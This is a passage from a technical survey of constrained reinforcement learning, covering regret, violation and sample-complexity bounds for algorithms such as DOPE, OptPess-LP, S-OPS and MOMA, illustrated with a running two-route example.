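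In 2022 Ying and others proved such a bound for a dual method, which solves an inner problem in every round. Two papers from 2023 gave the first last-iterate results for primal-dual methods. One, by Moskovitz and others, introduced ReLOAD, which uses optimistic gradient steps that anticipate the other player's next move. Müller and colleagues object that its proof concerns an idealised version whose updates cannot be computed efficiently. The other paper, by Ding and others, gave two methods for a single constraint. The first uses regularisation and keeps each action's probability above a small minimum. This restriction bounds the entropy term but requires solving a convex program at every update. Müller and colleagues later showed that the proof works without the restriction.

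The table gives Lu and colleagues' comparison of how many policy-gradient evaluations are needed to reach a final policy within ε of optimal. It leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Constraints | Rate | Evaluations at ε = 0.1 | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLOAD | several | none stated | – | idealised updates |
| Ding and others, first method | one | 1/ε⁶ | 1 million | every state possible at the start |
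| Ding and others, second method | one | log(1/ε) | few | constants may be unbounded |
| Müller and colleagues | several | 1/ε¹⁰ | 10 billion | finite episodes |
| Lu and colleagues, dual descent | several | 1/ε² | 100 | solves an inner problem each round |
| Lu and colleagues, primal-dual | several | 1/ε³·⁵ | 3,200 | accurate first policy |

Dual descent optimizes the multipliers directly. With an entropy bonus, each multiplier has exactly one best policy, so the dual function has a gradient, and ordinary gradient descent finds the multiplier whose policy meets the limit. In the two-route example with an entropy weight of 0.1, this multiplier is the penalty of about 1.68 found earlier. The final policy is the best one for the final multiplier, so the algorithm doesn't need to mix policies.

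A small entropy weight makes the policy very sensitive to the multiplier. At a weight of 0.1, an error of 0.1 in the multiplier moves the share of fast trips from 40% to 29% or 52%, depending on the direction of the error. At a weight of 0.01, the same error moves it to below 1% or to 99%. The multiplier therefore has to be more accurate when the entropy weight is smaller, and this requirement determines the rate.

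The primal-dual version of Lu and colleagues takes a single policy step per multiplier update, which avoids solving an inner problem in every round. Each update changes the multiplier only slightly, so the best policy also changes only slightly, and one step from the old policy nearly reaches it. A general bound on the remaining gap gives a rate of 1/ε⁵. If the first policy is already accurate, the gap after each step is proportional to the square of the gap before it, which improves the rate to 1/ε³·⁵. With n policy steps per update, the exponent is 2 + 3/2ⁿ, so two steps give 2.75 and three give 2.375, and the rate approaches that of dual descent as n grows.

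All the rates in this table assume exact evaluation of each policy. They measure computation in a known environment and don't include the additional work of exploring an unknown one. Even if the last policy is good, the policies used in earlier episodes may not have been.

### One long run with an average-reward goal

Some agents never restart, such as a controller that has to keep a network's average delay below a limit. Changing multipliers cause an extra difficulty for these agents because an optimistic planner's error depends on how much values vary across states, and each new multiplier changes the reward and hence all these values. Efficient algorithms had reached regret and violation of order T^(2/3) over T steps. Algorithms that reached √T either needed stronger assumptions about the environment, such as ergodicity, or had no efficient implementation.

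Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, reach √T with an algorithm that has no multiplier. They add to the state a number z, the sum of cost minus limit over all steps so far. The agent's reward becomes

r + Φ(z) − Φ(z′),

where z′ is the value of z after the step. The potential Φ is zero for negative z, rises as a parabola up to z = √T and then continues as a straight line with slope 2/ρ. Its slope acts as a multiplier that depends on the state. More accumulated excess means a higher price for further excess, but the reward function on the enlarged state space never changes. The agent can therefore use optimistic value iteration as in an unconstrained problem.

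Over the whole run the potentials telescope, so the total equals the ordinary reward minus Φ at the final z. This gives

regret + Φ(z) ≤ order √T.

The regret bound follows because Φ is never negative. To bound the violation z, the proof again uses duality, which limits the reward the agent can gain by overspending to about λ*z. Since λ* is at most 1/ρ and the slope of Φ reaches 2/ρ, a large z would contradict the inequality, so z is also of order √T. The slope plays the same role as the cap B in the episodic proof.

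Suppose the two-route agent makes 10,000 choices with ρ = 0.2. The slope of Φ is then 0.1z, which reaches the multiplier 1.6 at z = 16. An agent that knows the environment would build up an excess of 16 and hold it there by taking the fast route 40% of the time. Over a million steps the excess would be 160, which is a smaller share of the run.

This guarantee also lets violations cancel out, because z is a signed sum. The algorithm plans in blocks of √T steps, and only the final value of z matters within a block, so taking 40 fast trips and then 60 safe ones scores the same as interleaving them.

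Yu, Bae and Lee assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from states that every policy eventually leaves for good. They also assume that the learner knows the rewards, the costs, the Slater margin and how strongly the starting state affects long-run totals, so only the transition probabilities are unknown. The running time is long, of order S²A · T^2.5, so a million steps would take on the order of 10¹⁵ · S²A operations. In a simulation with 32,000 steps, the algorithm had lower regret and violation than a recent primal-dual method, while the violations of two other baselines grew linearly with the number of steps.

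### From linear limits to convex constraints

The proof of zero gap still works when the limits are replaced by a condition g(x) ≤ 0, where g is a convex function of the occupancy measure x. The average of two occupancy measures still has the average of their rewards, and by convexity its g is at most the average of their g values, so the best attainable reward is still a concave function of the limit on g. The multiplier bound and the step from one inequality to two bounds also carry over, because they use only the tangent inequality.

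The Slater condition becomes essential. Suppose the constraint for the two routes is that the square of expected harm may not exceed zero, so only the safe route complies. If the agent takes the fast route with a small probability w, it gains 0.8w, while the square of the expected harm is only 0.25w². For λ above 1.6, the best choice is w = 1.6/λ, which beats the safe route by 0.64/λ. This gap shrinks as λ grows but stays positive for every finite λ.

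The policy update does not carry over directly from linear constraints, because V(x) − λg(x) is curved when λ is fixed. No fixed scalar reward represents it, so the learner has to use a gradient or the double duality of Li and colleagues. The last-iterate results above cover only linear constraints. State augmentation also becomes harder, because a curved function of d averages is not a sum over steps, so the state would have to include all d running totals.

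For a target set C, a natural choice of g is the distance from the measurement vector to C. It is never negative, so no policy has slack in the usual sense. A bound on the multiplier survives if some policy π₀ has a measurement vector surrounded by a ball of radius ρ inside C. Take any policy π at distance d from C and mix it with π₀ in the ratio ρ to d. The mixture lies in C, so its reward is at most V*, and rearranging gives

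V(π) ≤ V* + d · (V* − V(π₀))/ρ.

Penalizing the distance to C also prevents violations from cancelling out, because a policy deep inside C has a distance of zero, not a negative value that could offset a violation. In the two-route example, the penalty becomes λ times the larger of 0 and expected harm − 0.2. At λ = 2, the agent gains from more fast trips up to a share of 40% and loses beyond it, so the correct mixture is the only optimum. The penalty can single out this mixture because it applies to the expected harm of the whole policy, whereas a scalar reward penalizes each trip separately. A learner that takes small policy steps (η = 0.1) would stay close to the limit once it gets there, with harm of at most about 0.21. This requires an estimate of the current policy's expected harm that is accurate enough to tell which side of the limit the policy is on.

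## Keeping within the constraint throughout learning

Even FlexDOME, whose strong violation stays nearly constant, lets some early episodes exceed the limit. Some applications, such as adjusting drug doses, cannot tolerate this. They require a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the learner runs has an expected cost within the limit τ, starting from the first episode.

### A safe policy to start from

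Without prior knowledge, no algorithm can guarantee that it will keep within the constraint throughout learning. The usual solution is to give the learner a baseline policy known to comply, which SWEET also needed for its reward-free exploration. In *DOPE*, Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) assume that the learner also knows the baseline's expected cost. The baseline may earn little reward and visit only part of the environment, so running it for longer cannot replace exploration.

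The baseline's expected cost must also be below the limit by some margin, again written κ, because the learner can try something new only by using that margin. In the two-route example, the safe route has reward 0.2 and harm 0, the fast route has reward 1 and harm 0.5, and the harm limit is 0.2, so the safe route is a baseline with κ = 0.2. If the agent has only an upper bound on the fast route's harm, it can mix in fast trips as SWEET does, rarely enough to stay within the limit even if the true harm equals the bound. Data from these trips lower the bound, which allows more fast trips.

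| Upper bound on the fast route's harm | Largest safe share of fast trips | Expected harm | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 20% | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| 0.80 | 25% | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| 0.60 | 33% | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 0.52 | 38% | 0.19 | 0.51 |

If the baseline's harm were 0.15, κ would be 0.05 and the first share 6%, so the agent would collect data on the fast route less than a third as quickly. If the baseline used up the whole limit, the agent could never take the fast route.

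### OptPess-LP

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) extends this idea to problems with many states and steps. Like ConRL, the paper's algorithm, OptPess-LP, plans with an estimated model and an error width for each estimate, but it adds a bonus to the costs where ConRL subtracts one. It also adds a bonus to the rewards, so it is optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost. Before each episode, it does the following.

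- Compute the baseline's expected total of the raised costs. If this is at or above the midpoint between the baseline's true cost and the limit, run the baseline.
- Otherwise, use a linear program to find the policy with the highest raised reward among all policies whose raised cost is within τ, and run that policy.

With high probability, the raised costs overstate every policy's true cost, so any policy that the program accepts is safe.

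The regret bound is harder to prove, because pessimism may exclude the constrained optimum π*. If the raised cost of π* exceeds the limit by e, and the baseline's raised cost is at least κ/2 below it, then a mixture that plays π* with probability w = (κ/2)/(κ/2 + e) and the baseline otherwise stays within the limit. In an episode of H steps, this mixture loses at most (1 − w)H of the optimal reward, which equals w · e · 2H/κ. The excess e can be as much as twice the total error width of π*, since the estimated cost may be one width too high and the algorithm then adds another. To make up for the loss, OptPess-LP therefore adds 4H/κ times the cost width to each reward, on top of the bonus for errors in the reward estimates. The mixture's planned reward is then at least the true optimum, and the program's policy does at least as well in the model.

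What remains is the model's error on the policies that the agent actually runs, which adds up to order √K over K episodes. The larger reward bonus multiplies this error by about H/κ. For S states and A actions, regret is of order

H³ √(S³AK) / κ,

plus a term that doesn't grow with K, except through logarithms. This term includes the reward lost while the agent runs only the baseline, for up to order H⁴S³A/min{κ, κ²} episodes. An earlier algorithm by Zheng and Ratliff also had no violations, but it needed known transition probabilities and its regret was of order T^(3/4) over T steps.

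### DOPE and the baseline phase

Bura and colleagues implemented OptPess-LP and found that it ran the baseline for very long periods. Pessimism about cost discourages the agent from visiting the states it knows least about, and the reward bonus wasn't enough to offset this. Their own algorithm, DOPE, adds optimism about the transition probabilities by letting the planner choose any transition model consistent with the data, along with the policy.

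An optimistic model could make a dangerous policy look safe, so DOPE adds a penalty to each cost. The penalty covers the error in the cost estimate plus H times the total error in the transition probabilities. Moving from the model to the real environment can raise a policy's cost by no more than this penalty, so a policy whose penalised cost is within the limit in the chosen model also stays within it in the real environment.

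DOPE runs the baseline for a fixed number of episodes, of order S²AH⁴/κ², after which the planning problem is feasible with high probability. Its leading regret term is SH³√(AK)/κ, smaller than OptPess-LP's by a factor of √S. For a grid with 64 cells, four actions, 30 steps and κ = 1, DOPE's bound gives about 13 billion initial baseline episodes and OptPess-LP's gives about 850 billion, ignoring constants and logarithms.

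Bura and colleagues tested the algorithms on small problems, including a media player that can request fast or slow delivery of data. The goal is to keep the player's buffer from running empty while using fast delivery in at most half of its 10 steps on average. The baseline was the best policy for a limit five times lower. DOPE and OptPess-LP never exceeded the limit, while the optimistic linear-programming algorithm of Efroni and colleagues often did. The growth of DOPE's regret slowed to a √K rate after the baseline phase, but OptPess-LP's regret was still growing linearly when the experiment ended.

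DOPE had somewhat lower regret with less cautious baselines, even though their smaller κ makes the regret bound worse. This is likely because these baselines collect more reward while the agent is running them, which the worst-case bound doesn't account for.

### The price of caution

All these algorithms in effect lower the limit. In the two-route example, lowering it from 0.2 to 0.15 reduces the best share of fast trips from 40% to 30% and the reward from 0.52 to 0.44. The loss of 0.08 equals the multiplier, 1.6, times the 0.05 cut in the limit.

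In general, lowering the limit by Δ reduces the best achievable reward by at most HΔ/ρ per episode, where ρ is the Slater margin. The argument is the same as for the null action in the knapsack setting, except that the learner mixes in the policy with the most slack, with weight Δ/ρ. In the example, the weight is 0.05/0.2 = 0.25 and the optimum and the safe route differ by 0.32, so the loss is again 0.25 × 0.32 = 0.08.

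The agent loses little reward if the safety margin shrinks over time, as in FlexDOME. With a margin of 0.2/√k in episode k, it would lose about 64 of a possible 5,200 in total reward over 10,000 episodes.

Tightening the limit can also help a learner that has no baseline. A second algorithm by Liu and colleagues, OptPess-PrimalDual, is given a cost below the limit that some policy achieves, but not the policy itself. Like other Lagrangian methods, it updates a multiplier, and it underestimates costs to encourage exploration. It also lowers the limit by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/√k. These reductions add up to a total that grows as √K and cancels the learner's accumulated estimation errors. Violation therefore stays below a constant however long the learner runs, with episodes below the limit offsetting those above it. The constant can be enormous. For the 64-cell grid with a slack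 of 1, it allows roughly 850 billion episodes at the highest possible cost.

Agarwal, Bai and Aggarwal (2021), in *Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Constraint Violations*, apply the same idea to a single long run. Their agent maximises a concave function of its average reward, subject to a convex constraint g ≤ 0 on its average costs. Their algorithm, UC-CURL, replans whenever the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled, and at step t it tightens the constraint by a margin proportional to √(ln t / t). The margin must shrink slowly enough to cover the estimation errors, but fast enough to avoid giving up too much reward. The average shortfall in utility is of order 1/√T after T steps.

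The "zero" in the title has a looser meaning than in OptPess-LP. According to a footnote, the agent may violate the constraint early on, and zero violation means an average violation of order 1/T.

The theorem also requires a great deal of slack. Costs lie between 0 and 1, so if there are d of them and g is L-Lipschitz, g can differ by at most Ld between any two policies. Agarwal and colleagues assume a policy with slack above LdS√A · T_M, where T_M is the longest expected time any policy takes to get from one state to another. If one policy has that much slack, every policy meets the constraint, so it has no effect. The constraint can matter under this assumption only if the designer knows a lower bound on the length of the run, which reduces the required slack. With 64 states, four actions, T_M = 100 and slack of Ld/10, the run must last at least about 4 × 10¹¹ steps.

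### Relaxed and strict feasibility

A learner that trains in a simulator can break the limit without harming anyone, so only the policy it returns has to comply. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022) distinguish two requirements for that policy. Under both, its reward must be within ε of the constrained optimum. Relaxed feasibility allows the policy to break the limit by up to ε, while strict feasibility allows no violation.

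The analysis assumes a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state-action pair the learner chooses. The learner samples every pair equally often and builds an estimated CMDP. It loosens the constraint limit slightly for relaxed feasibility and tightens the limit for strict feasibility. It then finds the best policy for each of a sequence of multipliers and returns the uniform mixture of these policies. Because the multipliers come from a finite grid, the proof only has to bound the estimation error for finitely many reward functions.

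Relaxed feasibility takes order SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples, the same as an unconstrained problem. Strict feasibility takes order

SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ρ²).

Strict feasibility takes more samples because the learner has to tighten the limit to be sure of complying, which can lower its reward. Discounted totals lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so tightening the limit by Δ can lower the reward by as much as Δ/((1 − γ)ρ). To keep this loss below ε, the learner can tighten the limit by only about ερ(1 − γ), and its estimates of the constrained total have to be at least that accurate. Replacing ε by ερ(1 − γ) in the relaxed rate gives the strict rate, which is larger by a factor of 1/((1 − γ)²ρ²). If the safest policy leaves slack ρ equal to a tenth of the largest possible total, strict feasibility takes 100 times as many samples.

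Vaswani and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid this factor in general. The learner doesn't need ρ in advance, since it can estimate ρ to within a factor of 2 using order SA/((1 − γ)³ρ²) further samples. For long-run average rewards, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) also obtains strict feasibility by tightening the estimated constraint by ερ/32, and the number of samples required grows as 1/(ε²ρ²).

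*Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (Liu, Yang and Vaswani, 2025) extends these results to linear MDPs with d_lin known features. Sampling every state-action pair may be impossible in these MDPs, so the learner samples only a small set of pairs whose features represent all the others well. It can combine any solver for unconstrained problems with any method for estimating a policy's cost. If both have error at most f, tightening the limit by 4f yields a strictly feasible policy that loses at most 16f/((1 − γ)ρ) in reward.

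### Sample complexity without a simulator

A learner without a simulator has to reach a state before it can collect data there. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) shows that this requirement doesn't necessarily make the problem harder. The table gives the rates without constants and logarithmic factors.

| Setting | Relaxed | Strict | Lower bounds |
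|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, tabular | SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) | SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ρ²) | match both rates |
| Simulator, linear | d_lin²/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) | d_lin²/((1 − γ)⁶ε²ρ²) | relaxed: lower by 1/(1 − γ); strict: none |
| Online, tabular | SAH³/ε² | SAH⁵/(ε²ρ²) | match both rates |

The first two rows are in samples and the last is in episodes. Liu, Yang and Vaswani conjecture that their strict rate has the right dependence on d_lin, ε and ρ. The lower bound for the online strict rate comes from the simulator setting. It also applies online because a simulator can generate whole episodes, so an online learner that beat the bound could be run on a simulator and beat it there too.

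The online rates don't have the extra factor of S in ConRL's sample complexity, which arose because the planned values depended on the same data as the transition estimates. Once the multiplier is fixed, planning is an ordinary problem that backward recursion can solve. The values from step h + 1 onwards then don't depend on the transition estimates for step h, so the errors at that step are easier to bound. The learner rounds its multipliers to a grid and updates its transition estimates only when a visit count has doubled, to limit the number of cases the proof has to cover.

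In the 64-cell grid with ε = 3, the relaxed rate gives about 770,000 episodes. With ρ = 3, the strict rate gives 77 million. These episode counts understate the computation, because the theorem also requires the learner to solve on the order of 10,000 planning problems before each episode in the relaxed case and a million in the strict case.

Strict feasibility here applies only to the returned mixture. During training, Liu, Li and Yang's learner underestimates costs to encourage exploration, so its early policies can exceed the cost limit.

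### Changing losses and two safety margins

OptPess-LP and DOPE assume the rewards stay the same from episode to episode. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) lets an adversary choose new losses before every episode, while costs keep a fixed distribution. The constraint is hard, meaning that with high probability every episode's policy must satisfy it. Regret compares the learner with the best fixed policy that satisfies the constraint.

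Their starting point is S-OPS, an algorithm that Stradi and others proposed in 2025. In each episode S-OPS picks a promising candidate policy, using optimistic cost estimates, and computes an upper bound U on its true cost. If U exceeds the limit τ, it runs the baseline instead with probability

λ = (U − τ) / (U − c₀),

where c₀ is the baseline's cost or an upper bound on it. Expected cost then stays within the limit. In the two-route example, if the candidate always takes the fast route and the upper bound is 0.8, the agent runs the baseline with probability 0.75, as in the second row of the first table. S-OPS needs no initial phase of running only the baseline, because the candidate always has some chance of being chosen.

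The original analysis gave regret of order √K/κ² for κ below 1. Zuo and Stradi reduce this to √K/κ by rearranging the formula for λ into

λ(τ − c₀) = (1 − λ)(U − τ).

Since τ − c₀ is at least κ, the chance λ of running the baseline is at most (1 − λ)(U − τ)/κ. The factor 1 − λ is the chance that the agent runs the candidate and gathers data about its cost. A large excess U − τ therefore adds much to the regret only when the agent is likely to gather the data that reduce that excess. The sum of (1 − λ)(U − τ) over all episodes grows only as √K.

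A small κ still hurts in every episode, although the environment may contain a much safer policy than the baseline. Suppose the designer provides a baseline that takes the fast route 38% of the time, and the learner doesn't know how harmful either route is. Then κ is 0.01, but ρ is 0.2 because of the safe route. A second algorithm by Zuo and Stradi, MA-OPS, first looks for a policy with more slack, without breaking the limit while it searches. It finds one with a margin of at least ρ/2 within order 1/(κρ) episodes, then runs S-OPS with that policy as its new baseline. Regret is of order

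√K/ρ + 1/(κρ).

The initial margin κ thus affects only a one-off amount of regret, and the rate at which regret grows depends on ρ. Over a million episodes of the example, ignoring other factors, S-OPS with the original baseline would have regret of 100,000, compared with 5,500 for MA-OPS. Zuo and Stradi prove a matching lower bound, so no safe algorithm can improve on the dependence on K, κ and ρ except by logarithmic factors.

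Stradi and others also give a version for a learner with no baseline. It finds a safe policy by itself, but its strong violation can reach order 1/ρ⁴ while it searches.

### Limits on every step

So far the limits have applied to a policy's expected total cost, which lets several harmless steps offset a dangerous one. A step-wise constraint requires every action's mean cost to stay within a threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, the two-route agent may never take the fast route, and its best reward falls from 0.52 to 0.2. Randomising no longer helps, because the constraint applies to each action the agent might take.

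The constraint also makes planning easier. A planner can identify the safe actions by working backwards from the last step. An action is safe if its mean cost is within the threshold and every state it can lead to has a safe action. Removing the unsafe actions leaves an ordinary MDP, which the Bellman recursion solves with a deterministic policy.

*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that must discover which actions are safe. Its algorithm, SVAE, assumes that a safe policy exists but doesn't need to be given one. SVAE keeps every action as a candidate until the data show with high confidence that the action's cost is too high or that it can lead to a state with no safe action. It plans optimistically for reward among the remaining candidates.

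The agent will therefore take some unsafe actions. Over K episodes, the total excess over the threshold is at most of order H√(SAK) + S²AH², and safe steps don't offset unsafe ones. The total can be much smaller if unsafe actions are easy to recognise. The fast route's harm is 0.3 above the threshold, so the agent can rule it out after roughly 11 trips (1/0.3²), times a logarithmic factor. If the gap were only 0.01, it would take about 10,000 trips, but each would add only 0.01 to the total. An earlier method by Shi and others avoided such violations entirely, but the learner had to know in advance part of the safe region and which transitions were possible.

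Step-wise constraints can speed up learning about reward. SVAE's regret depends on how much the total reward of safe policies varies by chance, and removing unsafe actions can also remove the random transitions that cause this variation. Without this variation, regret grows only as a power of log K. The bound has a separate term for how hard it is to rule out unsafe actions, and the lower bound of Zuo, Stradi and colleagues shows that any algorithm's regret must depend on both this difficulty and the variation in reward.

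## Opponents and constraints that change over time

S-OPS and MA-OPS allow an adversary to choose the losses, but they assume that costs have a fixed distribution and that nobody else influences the agent's next state. A delivery robot violates the first assumption if its routes become more dangerous in winter, and the second if it shares the road with other drivers. An agent can still learn to reach a fixed target set against an opponent who interferes with its movements and measurements. But if the constraints change arbitrarily, it cannot in general match the best policy that satisfies them on average.

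### Vector-valued Markov games

A Markov game is an MDP in which two players act at the same time, and both actions affect the next state. Yu and colleagues study games that return a vector of d measurements between 0 and 1 at each step. The agent knows these vectors but not the transition probabilities, and it observes the opponent's actions. It tries to bring its total measurement vector per episode, averaged over K episodes, close to a convex target set C.

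Blackwell's condition carries over to this setting. For a fixed weight vector θ, the agent plays an ordinary zero-sum Markov game in which it tries to keep the weighted total θ · z low. Let V*(θ) be the lowest expected total that the agent can guarantee. The target set C is approachable if V*(θ) ≤ h(θ) for every θ, where h(θ) is again the largest value of θ · x over x in C.

In each episode, Yu and colleagues' algorithm, MOMA, does the following.

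- Work backwards from the last step to estimate the weighted total that follows each pair of actions in each state. Subtract an exploration bonus and solve the resulting matrix game, which gives the agent its policy.
- Play this policy for one episode, then update the transition estimates and the average measurement vector.
- Choose the next θ. It either points from the nearest point of C to the current average, as in Blackwell's strategy, or comes from a gradient step that uses the support function h.

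Blackwell's player knows the payoff of every pair of moves, so it doesn't need to explore. In a Markov game, the agent has to learn which states actions lead to, and the bonus makes its planning optimistic, as in ConRL. With high probability, the planned total is no higher than V*(θ), and therefore no higher than h(θ). Apart from random fluctuations, the actual total can exceed h(θ) only because of errors in the model, which shrink with each visit. An opponent can keep the agent from learning an action's effects by never using that action, but this doesn't harm the agent as long as the action stays unused.

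After K episodes, the distance to C is at most of order

√( min{d, S} · dH⁴SAB / K ),

where B is the number of actions available to the opponent and the formula omits logarithms.

Miryoosefi and Jin also extend their explore-first method to two-player games. The exploration phase must cover every action the opponent might later take, so the learner must control both players while it explores, for example in a simulator. MOMA, by contrast, can play against a real opponent from the first episode.

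### Unreachable targets and fixed opponents

If Blackwell's condition fails, let δ be the smallest amount by which C must expand in every direction to become approachable. The same algorithm then guarantees a distance to C of at most δ plus the error above, without needing δ as an input.

Suppose the two-route agent must keep average harm at or below 0.2 and average reward at or above 0.5. The safe route has reward 0.2 and no harm, and the fast route has reward 1. In each episode, an opponent sets the fast route's harm to either 0.5 or 0.8. If the opponent always chooses 0.8, the agent gets closest to the target by taking the fast route 31% of the time, with average harm 0.25 and reward 0.45. This is 0.07 from the target, so δ is 0.07. If the opponent always chooses 0.5, some mixtures of the two routes meet both requirements, but the theorem still guarantees only a distance of 0.07. A stronger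 guarantee would compare the agent with the best reply to the opponent's actual choices. Yu and colleagues rule this out for Markov games because it is computationally hard even when the return is a single number.

An opponent that never changes its policy is part of the environment, so the game reduces to a constrained MDP. The agent can then use the variance-based bonus mentioned earlier, which is smaller where the value of the next state varies little. The bonus doesn't work against a changing opponent, because the value of a state depends on what the opponent will do there. Against a fixed opponent, it reduces the factor H⁴SAB in the distance bound to H³SA. For 30-step episodes and an opponent with four actions, the number of episodes needed for a given accuracy falls by a factor of 120. For a fixed number of measurements, the rate matches the lower bound for ordinary MDPs up to logarithms,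 but the best dependence on d is unknown.

In the fixed-opponent case, Yu and colleagues' algorithm can also minimise a convex cost function of the average vector. It keeps one weight vector for the distance to C and another for the cost function, and plans for a weighted sum of the two. The proof requires the boundary of C to cross the boundary of the achievable set at an angle, instead of requiring a Slater margin. If the two boundaries only touched, a tiny violation could reduce the cost function disproportionately.

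### Why changing constraints rule out low regret

When costs change over time, the obvious benchmark is the best fixed policy whose average cost over all episodes is within the limit. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009) proved in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* that, in general, no learner can keep both its regret against this benchmark and its constraint violation sublinear (growing more slowly than the number of episodes).

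A variant of the two-route problem shows the difficulty. Average harm over 10,000 episodes may not exceed 0.2. In the first 5,000, the fast route has harm 0.4 and the safe route has none. After that, one of two things happens.

- The fast route becomes harmless. Its average harm over all episodes is then 0.2, so always taking it is allowed and earns 1 per episode.
- Both routes have harm 0.4. The safe route's average harm is then 0.2, so always taking the safe route is the only policy that complies.

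The learner has to choose its share of fast trips during the first half without knowing which of these will happen.

| Fast trips in the first half | Least possible regret if the fast route becomes harmless | Violation if both routes become harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4,000 | 0 |
| 50% | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 100% | 0 | 2,000 |

All these numbers grow in proportion to the number of episodes, so every choice leads to linear regret or linear violation in one of the two cases.

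The problem can arise even when some action complies in every round, unlike in the second half of the second case, where no route does. In the counterexample of Mannor and colleagues, average cost may not exceed 0. The first action always earns 1, and the opponent decides whether it costs 1 or −1. The second action always costs −1, which is below the limit, and never earns more than 0. The opponent keeps the first action's cost at 1 until the learner has used it in no more than three quarters of all rounds so far, then sets it to −1 for equally many rounds. At the end of each cycle, always using the first action would have cost 0 on average, so the benchmark earns 1. The learner has used this action in at most seven eighths of the rounds and so earns at most 7/8. If the learner never drops to three quarters, the first action's cost stays at 1 and the learner's average cost stays near 0.5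 or above.

Let q be the share of rounds in which the first action is expensive. The benchmark's reward is 1 for q up to ½ and then falls to 0 at q = 1, so it is not a convex function of q. Mannor and colleagues also prove that the learner can guarantee the largest convex function that lies on or below the benchmark, which here is 1 − q. At q = ½ the learner is guaranteed 0.5, compared with the benchmark's 1. The proof adds the frequencies of the opponent's actions to the payoff vector. The outcomes that earn at least the guaranteed reward and meet the constraint then form a convex set, so Blackwell's theorem applies. With a single constraint, no higher continuous function of q is attainable.

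This obstacle does not arise if the opponent can change only the rewards. The set of policies that comply is then fixed, so the benchmark's reward is a maximum of linear functions of the frequencies of the opponent's choices. Such a maximum is convex and therefore attainable.

### Fixed costs, weaker benchmarks and fractions of the optimum

In 2020, Qiu and others studied this case for MDPs with adversarial rewards and costs drawn from a fixed distribution. Their primal-dual algorithm has regret and violation of order √K, but slack in some episodes may cancel violations in others. The learner also needs full feedback, meaning the rewards and costs of all state-action pairs after each episode. In *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024) need only bandit feedback, meaning the rewards and costs of the pairs the agent visited. They bound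 the strong violation, which does not allow cancellation, and also treat the hard constraints of the previous section.

If the costs do change, one option is to compare the learner with a less demanding benchmark. *Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) uses a policy that must stay within its budget over every window of a given length. In the first case above, always taking the fast route has an average harm of 0.4 in any window within the first half, so it no longer qualifies.

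A learner can also aim for a fraction of the optimal reward. Suppose some policy, known to the learner or not, leaves slack of at least ρ in every episode, and no policy exceeds the limit by more than 1. Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026), in *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*, point out that a mixture complies in every episode if it plays the optimal policy with probability ρ/(1 + ρ) and the slack policy otherwise. A learner can therefore compete with this mixture, which earns at least ρ/(1 + ρ) of the optimal reward.

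This guarantee can be weak. In the two-route problem, the safe route has slack of 0.2, so the fraction is one sixth. Even if the optimum earns 1, the guarantee is only 0.17 per episode, less than the 0.2 earned by always taking the safe route. The mixture would earn 0.33, but the bound leaves out what the slack policy earns.

*A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Long-Term Constraints* (Germano, Stradi et al., 2023) introduced PDGD-OPS, the first algorithm of this kind for MDPs. It runs a no-regret learner for the policy against gradient descent on the multipliers. Under adversarial costs, it has sublinear violation and sublinear regret against the fraction ρ/(H + ρ) of the constrained optimum. H appears in this fraction because an episode can exceed the limit by up to H. Under random costs with a fixed distribution, regret and violation are of order √K if there is enough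 slack, and of order K^(3/4) otherwise. The algorithm does not need to know which case applies or the value of ρ. It requires full feedback, and its violation measure lets episodes below the limit offset those above it.

The slack requirement is demanding. With m constraints and K episodes, the slack ρ must be at least H√(20m)/K^(1/8). For one constraint and a slack of H/10, K must be at least about 1.6 × 10¹³.

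*Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2025) removes this condition and requires only bandit feedback. With random costs, its algorithm, WC-OPS, has regret and strong violation of order √K even if no policy has any slack. With adversarial costs, violation is of order √K when slack in some episodes can offset violations in others, and regret is of order √K against a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of the best reward attainable without any constraint. Here ρ is the slack at the worst step the policy might take. A policy with slack of 0.2 at every step has a total slack of 0.2H, so both papers' formulas give a fraction of one sixth, and the later paper's improvement is in the benchmark that this fraction multiplies.

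WC-OPS estimates each cost with a weighted average of past observations. All observations count equally while the total excess stays below a threshold that grows as √k with the episode number k, because random noise could cause an excess that large. Once the excess passes the threshold, newer observations get more weight, so the estimates can follow a change in costs. The threshold in the theorem is far too high for practical use. In the 64-cell grid of the earlier examples, the excess could not pass it before about 13 billion episodes, even without the logarithmic factor.

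### Bounds that grow with the amount of change

The impossibility result concerns costs that change a lot, and a learner can still compete with the full constrained optimum if they change only a little. Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints*, measure change by a number C (no longer the target set). For costs, they sum the distances between each episode's mean costs and the fixed cost table that best fits all episodes. C is the larger of this sum and the corresponding sum for rewards. Their algorithms keep both regret and strong violation at order √K + C.

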